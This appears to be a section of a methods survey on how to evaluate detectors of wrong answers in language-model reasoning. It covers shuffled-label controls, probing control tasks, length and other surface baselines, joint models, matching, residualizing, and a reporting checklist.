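*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses shuffled labels to control for position in a reasoning trace. Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from reasoning traces and inserted each one into a run in which the model answers directly. They trained probes to predict whether the insertion would produce the correct answer. Insertions from early in a trace succeed more often than later ones, so the researchers shuffled labels only among hidden states at the same position, separately in each fold. Probes with shuffled labels averaged 0.552 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.532 on Qwen 2.5 7B, while probes with real labels averaged 0.836 and 0.796.

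Position therefore explains very little of the result. But the shuffle doesn't rule out question difficulty, because it moves labels between questions. If insertions succeed more often on some questions, a probe that recognizes those questions would also beat this control. Shuffling labels within each question would test that. The same method works for error detectors when there are several attempts per problem. Bulut's four-token probe was at chance within problems, so shuffling labels within each problem should leave its pooled score almost unchanged.

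To control for length, the researcher sorts the answers into bands by token count and shuffles the labels within each band. Answers in the same band still differ somewhat in length, as they did in Braun and colleagues' ten bins. Shuffling breaks the link between those differences and the label, so wide bands make the test too easy. To control for template and length together, the researcher shuffles labels only among answers that share a template and a length band.

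Groups shrink quickly when cues are combined. Twelve templates and ten length bands make 120 groups, so 1,000 answers leave about eight in each. If 10% of the answers are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, about 43% of the groups contain no errors, and shuffling labels within those groups changes nothing. With one answer per group, every shuffle reproduces the real labels and p is always 1. Failing a test with such small groups is not evidence that template and length explain the detector's score.

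Small groups also limit how low the p-value can go. Five pairs with one wrong answer each have only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so even a perfect detector can't get a valid p-value below 1/32, or about 0.03. Phipson and Smyth note that (k + 1)/(m + 1) can be far too conservative when there are so few arrangements.

The researcher should report how many answers are in groups that contain both labels. If the number is low, widening the length bands or merging templates with similar error rates helps. The researcher can also fit a baseline to all the surface features, sort the answers into five or ten bands by its predicted risk, and shuffle the labels within each band. This keeps the groups large but controls only for what the baseline has captured.

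### Shuffling whole groups

The third kind of shuffle tests whether a detector recognizes problems it saw in training. The researcher gives each problem one random label, shared by all attempts at it, and then splits the attempts at random between training and test data. The labels have nothing to do with correctness, but a detector that recognizes a problem in the test data can repeat the label it learned for that problem, which will raise its AUROC above 0.5.

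This test comes from medicine. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) studied programs that diagnose Parkinson's disease from phone recordings. Each person contributed many recordings, and researchers often split these at random between training and test sets. In a review that Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite, 28 of 62 papers with repeated measurements did so. A program could then learn to recognize a person's voice and recall that person's diagnosis, which they call identity confounding.

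They reassigned the diagnoses person by person, kept the random split, and retrained the program 1,000 times. With voice recordings from 22 people, the AUROCs under shuffled diagnoses centered on 0.95. The AUROC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of that range, so there was little or no sign that the program had learned anything about the disease. In a finger-tapping task, also with 22 people, the real AUROC was in the upper tail of the shuffled ones, suggesting that the program had learned something about the disease as well as about identity. The shuffled AUROCs fell as the number of people grew, because a larger group is harder to memorize. For error detectors, the riskiest datasets are therefore those with few problems or templates and many attempts at each.

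A more direct check is to train a classifier to name the group each example comes from. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* did this with movement recordings, and under a random split the classifier identified every child correctly. But this shows only that the groups can be recognized. The shuffle measures how much a detector learns to recognize them when it is trained on the labels "correct" and "incorrect" instead of group names.

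A patient in these studies has one diagnosis, but a model can solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others. Chaibub Neto and colleagues say their method isn't directly applicable when one subject has several labels, and suggest restricted permutations, such as shuffling within groups, as a possible alternative. When attempts at the same problem have different outcomes, the whole-group shuffle can still reveal that a detector recognizes problems. But the scores from shuffled labels aren't a proper reference for the real score, because the shuffle gives every attempt at a problem the same label.

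If all attempts at each problem share a label, whole-group shuffling is also the right way to get a p-value under a grouped split. Suppose a model always fails ten problems and always solves ten others, with 50 attempts at each. A worthless detector gives each problem a random score, the same for all 50 attempts. Its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so 0.63 would be unremarkable. A global shuffle treats the 1,000 attempts as independent and produces AUROCs with a standard deviation of only 0.018, so the same 0.63 would appear to be seven standard deviations above chance.

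The whole-group shuffle can also check a grouped split. If the researcher keeps all attempts at a problem on one side of the split and gives each problem its own random label, the average score should be 0.5. To check for leakage through shared templates, the researcher can give each template one random label and split by problem. This test would suit Goel and colleagues' arithmetic data, which they split by problem but not by template.

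### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), an influential paper on probing, also assigns one random label to a whole group. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe might reach high accuracy by memorizing each word's usual tag, regardless of the sentence. To measure how well a probe can memorize, they built a control task in which every distinct word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it throughout the training and test data. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

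| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorizing. Cutting it to ten hidden units made it much less able to memorize, with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, didn't reliably help. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4.

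A permutation test compares the real score with many shuffled ones and returns a p-value for a particular hypothesis. A control task instead measures how well the probe can learn an arbitrary rule, and its result is the difference between the real and control scores. The control score should normally be above chance, because each word keeps the same random label in training and test. The whole-group shuffle is close to a control task that uses problems instead of words.

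This consistency is easy to overlook. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". If a researcher reads this as a separate random label for each example, any probe will score near chance on held-out control examples. Selectivity is then roughly accuracy minus chance, so it adds no information beyond the accuracy itself.

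Selectivity has weaknesses even when the control task is built correctly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible model for that task only memorizes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. Selectivity would rank it the worst of the probes, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states can't encode a randomly labeled control task. Hidden states do encode word identity, which is all the control task requires.

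The same objection applies to error detectors. Suppose a probe scores 0.80 on real labels under a random split and 0.75 when each problem has a random label. The second score shows that the probe can recognize problems, but that doesn't mean recognition accounts for 0.75 of the first score and error detection for only the remaining 0.05.

Mehrafarin and Konstas ran both kinds of control. When they gave each position in the trace one fixed random label, the probes averaged 0.615 on LLaMA and 0.599 on Qwen, higher than in the within-position shuffle. The hidden states therefore contain some information about position, but the within-position shuffle better measures how much position helps with the real labels, because it keeps each position's actual success rate.

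If memorization is a concern, changing the test data can be more informative than subtracting a control score. Earlier studies had found that probes often did about as well on untrained networks as on real language models. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets used to probe for grammar. Depending on the dataset, a probe could classify between 3% and 98% of the test items by memorizing the training label of a repeated word or phrase. When they removed those items, accuracy fell more for untrained networks than for real models on 11 of the datasets, and the real models' advantage became clear. For error detectors, a grouped split also keeps items that could be memorized out of the test set.

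### Which control exposes which fault

Each shuffled run in the table must repeat every step that used the labels. "Shuffled score" means the detector's average AUROC on held-out data across those runs, except in the first row, which covers the fault of holding out no data.

| Fault | Control that exposes it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on the training examples | Global shuffle | Shuffled score far above 0.5 |
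| Choosing the best layer on the test data | Global shuffle | Shuffled score above 0.5 |
| Selecting features with the test labels | Global shuffle | Shuffled score above 0.5 |
| Reading the template or dataset | Shuffle within templates or datasets | Shuffled score close to the real one |
| Reading length | Shuffle within length bands | Shuffled score close to the real one |
| Reading problem difficulty | Shuffle within problems | Shuffled score close to the real one |
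| Remembering problems from training | One random label per problem, random split | Shuffled score above 0.5 |
| Remembering templates despite a split by problem | One random label per template, same split | Shuffled score above 0.5 |
| Using a probe that memorizes easily | Control task | Low selectivity |
| Using a grader that shares the detector's bias | None of these; human ratings or a different grader | Detector's score predicts the grader's mistakes |

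## Measuring what a detector adds to the baselines

A shuffled-label control can show that a detector does better than a surface feature, but anyone deciding whether to run the detector also needs to know how much it adds. Researchers measure this by subtracting the baseline's AUROC from the detector's, comparing a joint model with and without the detector, matching answers on surface features, or residualizing the detector's score. These methods measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same detector.

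Suppose a test set has 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, and 60 of the wrong ones and 20 of the correct ones are long. Length alone, recorded as long or short, then has an AUROC of 0.70. The first of three hypothetical detectors flags every long answer as risky. The second uses evidence unrelated to length, and flags half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the correct ones, whether they are long or short. The third flags half of the short wrong answers and nothing else.

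| Detector | Alone | Minus length | Joint model with length | Among answers of equal length | Residualized on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of length | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Separate evidence | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Short errors only | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The copy and the detector with separate evidence both tie with length, but only the second improves a joint model. The detector of short errors scores 0.10 below length but produces the best joint model, because it catches errors that length misses.

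### The paired difference

The simplest measure is

difference = AUROC(detector) − AUROC(baseline),

with both scored on the same answers. It tells a user which of the two to choose if they can only have one. Kazei's margins on ConfabQA were differences of this kind, in accuracy instead of AUROC.

Scoring the detector and the baseline on the same answers makes the comparison much more precise, because an unusually easy test set raises both scores. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8. The difference then has a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.028 for two separate test sets. A difference of 0.03 would be 2.4 standard errors from zero with the same answers and 1.1 with separate test sets.

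The usual significance test is DeLong's, which divides the difference by an estimate of its standard error that accounts for the correlation between the two scores (*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*). *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* states that the test assumes both models were trained and fixed beforehand and the test examples are an independent random sample. Most reasoning data include several attempts at each problem, which are not independent, so resampling problems is a safer way to get the interval for the difference, as with within-problem scores.

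The paired difference can't detect complementary information, as the table shows. It also depends heavily on the baseline and the dataset. Length alone scores from chance to 0.965 across tasks, so a detector that beats length by 0.10 on one benchmark may have a very different lead on another.

### The joint model

A joint model predicts errors from the surface features x and the detector's score s together, for example with

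P(wrong) = σ(a + b·x + c·s).

The researcher fits a second model on x alone and subtracts its held-out performance from that of the joint model. The difference shows whether the detector is worth adding for someone who already has the baseline.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced this comparison for probes of grammar. Earlier studies had usually subtracted a baseline's score from the probe's, which they write as Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B), where φ(X) is the hidden state and B the baseline's input. They proposed

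Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]),

in which both probes receive the baseline's input and the second gets zeros in place of the hidden state. Their motivating example is a hidden state that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word alone doesn't settle it. Such cases are rare, so the hidden state would lose to a simple word baseline, although it contains exactly what that baseline lacks.

The choice of measure changed one of their results. In predicting part of speech from ELMo, the first layer's hidden states beat the word baseline by 0.20 bits of average log loss and the second layer's by 0.16 bits, which suggests that the information fades. When both probes also included the word baseline, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent fading was therefore a loss of information that the word itself already provides.

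The gain can be negative in a small sample, as in one of Bulut's tests of early signals, but not with unlimited data, because the joint model can always give the hidden state zero weight. The gain also depends on the kind of model the researcher fits. If a linear baseline misses a curved effect of length and the detector captures it, the gain includes information that a more flexible baseline could have found.

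For error detectors, adding the probe's score as one extra feature is usually easier than adding thousands of hidden-state dimensions. That score must come from answers outside the probe's training data. A probe can rank its own training questions perfectly, as Tran's did, so a joint model fitted on those questions would give all the weight to the probe's score. A sound procedure is to train the probe on one set of problems, fit the baseline and joint models on a second, and test both models on a third.

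Researchers disagree somewhat about how to test the gain for significance. The same problem arises in medicine, where researchers who add a new marker to an established risk model often test the marker's coefficient in the joint model and then also compare the two models' AUROCs. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* recommends the coefficient test, because AUROC tests have serious problems when one model contains all the features of the other. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* accepts DeLong's test, which compares AUROCs, even for such models, as long as the researcher fixes both models before scoring them on independent data. Researchers normally evaluate error detectors on held-out test sets, so comparing AUROCs is reasonable there.

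### Matching

Matching compares wrong and correct answers only when they share a surface feature. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, such as length bands within each template, and computes

matched AUROC = Σ n_g × AUROC_g / Σ n_g,

where n_g is the number of wrong–correct pairs in group g. The within-problem AUROC is the special case that matches on the problem, and there probes commonly score 0.6 to 0.75 on finished or nearly finished answers.

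Matching tests whether the detector can rank answers that are similar on the matched features. Its main advantage over residualizing is that it requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship between length and risk. But the width of the bands matters as much as in a within-group shuffle, and narrow bands leave many answers without a match. The answers that remain may not be typical. For instance, if nearly all very long traces are wrong, matching on length discards most of them, including errors that the detector may catch easily.

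A matched AUROC also can't be compared directly with a pooled one. In the example, the detector of short errors scores 0.68 among answers of equal length but 0.60 overall.

### Residualizing

Residualizing predicts the detector's score from surface features and keeps the part left over. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, apply it to length. They fit a straight line to the uncertainty scores u of a set of answers, with |y| for the number of tokens in answer y:

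û(y) = α|y| + β.

The corrected score is u(y) − û(y), which requires no correctness labels. In tests with three models on eight translation datasets, where output quality varied only slightly with length, the correction helped the summed token probability most. Its prediction-rejection ratio rose by an average of 0.09 to 0.18, depending on how the translations were graded. This ratio measures how much average quality improves as a user discards the most uncertain outputs, scaled so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

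In school mathematics, longer answers really are more often wrong, so removing the whole length trend would throw away useful information. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line, q̂(y) = δ|y| + γ, which predicts quality from length using graded answers. They then put that trend back:

corrected score = u(y) − û(y) − q̂(y).

q̂ has a minus sign because higher quality means lower uncertainty. On GSM8K, the correction raised the ratio for Gemma 2 9B from 0.25 to 0.36 for perplexity and from 0.29 to 0.40 for average token entropy. The gain over the best uncorrected score was smaller. One of Gemma's uncorrected scores had already reached 0.39, and for Llama 3.1 8B the best result rose from 0.36 to 0.40.

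Apart from a constant, the corrected score equals u(y) − (α + δ)|y|, which is the original score plus a fixed multiple of length. For perplexity on GSM8K, both slopes are negative, so the correction adds length as a sign of risk. The GSM8K gain therefore shows that perplexity and length work well together, as in a joint model. It isn't evidence that perplexity contains a strong signal independent of length.

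Residualizing can go wrong when a straight line fits the data badly, which Vashurin and colleagues warn is likely in multi-step reasoning. Althoubi used ranks for this reason when he residualized hedging counts.

Another problem is that a residual can be uncorrelated with length and still contain information about it. In the example with separate evidence, the detector flags 40% of long answers and 23% of short ones. Subtracting these averages gives long answers a score of 0.60 if flagged and −0.40 if not, and short answers 0.77 or −0.23. Unflagged long answers now score lower than unflagged short ones, though they are more likely to be wrong, so the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. For the detector of short errors, the subtraction happens to put long answers above unflagged short ones. The residual therefore ranks answers partly by length, which raises the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.82.

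The four residuals in the separate-evidence example are also all different, so a decision tree given only the residual can identify exactly which answers are long. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confound-leakage* that removing a confound from a machine-learning model's inputs can itself leak information about the confound. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a likely case. The researchers expected their predictions of cognitive test scores to get worse after they removed the effects of age, sex and education, but the predictions improved slightly. According to the paper, the risk is greatest when there are many features and the confounds are strongly related to the target. Both conditions are common for probes, which take thousands of dimensions as input. After residualizing hidden states, a researcher should check whether the same kind of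 classifier can still predict length from them.

### A probe against eleven text features

Subhnil and colleagues used three of the four measures to test how well a probe detects wrong answers. They gave 35,854 hard mathematics problems to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model usually attempted each problem four times, producing 144,000 traces per model. The probe was a small transformer that read hidden states from two layers at each step of the trace. The strongest baseline was a gradient-boosted classifier that used eleven text features, including the frequency of checking and backtracking sentences, the position of the final answer, and the number and average length of sentences. They kept all attempts at a problem on the same side of the split.

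A probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the strongest baseline by at least 0.05 and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The 0.05 margin was set before the probes were evaluated.

| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, gradient boosting | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
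| Probe minus gradient boosting (95% interval) | 0.035 (0.032 to 0.039) | 0.036 (0.032 to 0.040) |
| Gain from adding the probe to the text features | 0.037 (0.034 to 0.040) | 0.041 (0.037 to 0.045) |
| Probe after residualizing | 0.729 | 0.722 |

The probe beat the text features, but by less than the margin. The intervals are narrow enough to support both conclusions, unlike the much wider interval in Bulut's pre-registered test. If the baseline had been logistic regression, the probe would have led by 0.059 and 0.071, which a less careful researcher would have reported as a pass.

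Adding the probe to the text features raised the baseline score to about 0.815 and 0.813, only 0.002 and 0.004 above the probe alone. The text features therefore added almost nothing to the probe. The probe may pick up the same cues as the baseline plus something more, which could be internal evidence of error or visible cues that the eleven features leave out.

The last row shows the probe's AUROC after Subhnil and colleagues controlled for trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. A score of 0.72 to 0.73 is good evidence that the probe does more than track those five variables. But it doesn't show that the probe has this much signal beyond the text baseline, because the five controls differ from the baseline's eleven text features. The text baseline might also have kept much of its score with the same controls.

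A fixed margin prevents researchers from counting every positive difference as a success, but results near the margin should be interpreted carefully. In another test, a classifier distinguished problems that the model couldn't solve from problems where an attempt had gone wrong partway through. It beat the strongest of twelve baselines by 0.055 on the 8B model and 0.049 on the 4B model. Only the 8B result meets the 0.05 margin, but the intervals for both models included 0.05 in every repetition, so the test gives no real evidence of a difference between the models.

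### Locating the step that fails

Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether a probe could find the step where a trace became unrecoverable. They restarted the model from many points in each wrong trace and measured how often it still reached the correct answer. They defined the failing step as the first one from which the success rate stayed at or below 10% for the rest of the trace. About 39% of the 4B model's wrong traces had such a step. In most of the others, the model rarely or never succeeded even when it started from the beginning.

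Failing steps tend to come late, so the baseline used only trace length. For a trace with L steps, it predicted step f × (L − 1), rounded, with the fraction f chosen on other problems. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the failing step. On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, the baseline found 46.9% of the failing steps. The probe trained for this task averaged 46.3% over five runs with one training setting and 45.2% over five runs with another.

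The probe did not beat the rule in any of the ten runs. This is not decisive, because all ten used the same test problems and the result is close to a tie, with an interval for the better setting from 2.6 points below the rule to 1.4 points above it. Averaging the five probes from that setting gave a lead of 2.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0, while averaging the other five gave a lead of 1.7 points, with an interval that included zero. On the 8B model, the one probe tested was clearly worse than the rule, scoring 40% to 43%, depending on its inputs, compared with 50% for the rule.

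The probe could tie with the rule even if it hadn't simply learned the rule. In each run, exactly one of the two was right on 32% to 37% of the traces, and always choosing the right one would have found about 64% of the failing steps. These disagreements could mean that the probe has other information, but a noisy imitation of the rule would also disagree with it. The averaged probes' lead over the rule is better evidence of other information, because averaging removes much of the noise. However, the rule uses the same fraction for short and long traces, and a more flexible function of length might have matched the averaged probes.

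The researchers describe two problems that could have lowered the probes' scores. An error in handling padded text made the probes read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. The researchers didn't rerun the tests with corrected positions. The probe that detected wrong answers used the same stored states, so its score of 0.81 may also be too low.

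The step labels are also noisy. Each depends on 4 to 16 restarts at every second step, and two rounds of labeling disagreed about the type of failure for 84 of 815 shared traces. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the bigger problem, and they don't know what score a perfect detector could reach. The correctness labels are less of a concern, because fixing known grading errors changed detection AUROC by at most 0.004.

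To find out whether a detector uses a cue, a researcher has to change the cue, as Braun and colleagues did when they padded the reasoning with counting. A weaker check, which needs no new data, is to correlate the detector's score with the cue separately among correct answers and among wrong answers. In the opening example, the score of the detector that copies length correlates perfectly with length in both groups, while the score of the detector with separate evidence has no correlation with length in either.

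### If length is a product of uncertainty

The most serious objection to controlling for length is that the model's uncertainty may be what makes a trace longer. If a model writes "wait" and tries another approach because it is unsure, then trace length partly reflects that uncertainty, and controlling for length removes some of what the detector is supposed to find. Devic and colleagues' account of forking tokens implies this, while Althoubi draws the opposite conclusion from the same correlation, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

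The loss can be large. Suppose a model's internal uncertainty follows a bell curve for correct answers and the same curve shifted up by 1.2 standard deviations for wrong ones. A detector reads this uncertainty exactly, and trace length equals the uncertainty plus random noise with half the curve's standard deviation. With equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, the detector scores 0.80 and length scores 0.78. The detector's score drops to 0.62 when its output is residualized on length, and to 0.65 among traces of equal length. The detector never uses length, and length predicts errors only because it reflects the uncertainty, but a researcher might conclude from these drops that the detector mostly measures length.

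It can help to compare the joint model with both length alone and the detector alone. In this example, the detector adds 0.03 to length, but length adds nothing to the detector. If the detector were a noisy copy of length, it would add nothing to length, but length would add to it. Subhnil and colleagues' results resemble the first pattern. This is not conclusive, because a probe that picked up length along with other visible cues could produce the same pattern.

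Whether to control for length depends on the claim. If the claim is that the detector helps users catch errors, there is no reason to remove a signal that works, so the researcher should report the length baseline and the gain from adding the detector to it. If the claim is that the detector finds something a reader couldn't get from the length of the text, the researcher must control for length, even though this removes a useful signal, because the claim is only about what the detector finds beyond length.

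When a paper claims that its detector measures the model's uncertainty, the raw score may overstate the detector's contribution and the length-controlled score may understate it. The results should therefore include both, along with an experiment that changes length directly. The model's uncertainty can't have caused features fixed before the model starts to answer, such as template, dataset and number of options, so the paper should always control for them when its claim is about a particular attempt. It should also control for truncation at the token limit, since the researcher chose the limit.

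### From scores to decisions

A better AUROC is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Althoubi tested this with voting, where a model answers a problem eight times and the most common answer is chosen. He weighted the votes by each of six signals separately: a probe, token entropy, log-probability, length, agreement and hedging. A seventh method used a fitted combination of all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, the seven methods gave 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote.

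None of the tests found a significant improvement from the weighted vote over the plain one after correction for multiple tests. Before correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would be expected to produce up to 14. The two votes had the same outcome in 98.5% of cases. In the remaining 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so the net gain was about 127 decisions out of 65,576 if the plain vote was right in the rest. With so few differences, most individual tests had little chance of finding an improvement, so the small net gain is stronger evidence than the p-values that weighting adds little.

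Voting is a hard test for an error detector because weights can change the result only when the eight answers are split and the detector can rank attempts at the same problem. Althoubi didn't test uses where the detector only has to recognize hard problems, such as choosing which ones to send to a stronger model. He notes that his results don't cover methods that discard low-confidence answers, or votes with more than eight samples.

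Althoubi's test of the six-signal combination is relevant to more uses. He fitted the combination on MATH-500 and compared it with agreement, the best single signal. The combination improved the average AUROC by 0.0118 over all five benchmarks, including MATH-500. On the four new benchmarks, the average change was −0.0003, and three models gained while five lost. The changes ranged from −0.039 for Gemma-3-27B to +0.030 for Olmo-3-Think-32B, and nobody could have known from the MATH-500 results which models would gain.

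One reason may be that the best weights differ between models. For Qwen3-8B, a higher log-probability on the answer raised the fitted combination's estimate that the answer was correct when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on. Thresholds transferred even worse than rankings. A combination fitted on Gemma and applied to Olmo had an average gap of 0.343 between predicted and actual accuracy, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo. Subhnil and colleagues measured their gain of about 0.04 from adding a probe to text features on new problems from the same collection, so it could also shrink or disappear on a new benchmark.

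### What to report

Some of these items follow Althoubi's recommendations, and most need no additional model runs.

1. The claim that the score should support, and the smallest gain that would matter, both fixed before the test.
2. The AUROC of the detector, of length alone, of the strongest baseline and of the joint model, all on the same held-out answers, with intervals from resampling problems.
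3. The within-problem or matched AUROC, with the number of answers that remained after matching.
4. For a residualized score, the variables removed, the method used, and the score before and after.
5. The number of wrong and correct answers, the token limit, and the share of truncated and unreadable answers, separately for each dataset.
6. The grader and its measured error rate, and the guessing ceiling for multiple-choice questions.
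7. The result on at least one new benchmark, without refitting the detector, the baselines or the threshold.
8. The effect on a real decision, such as the accuracy of the remaining answers when a user discards the riskiest 20%, compared with the same decision based on the best baseline.
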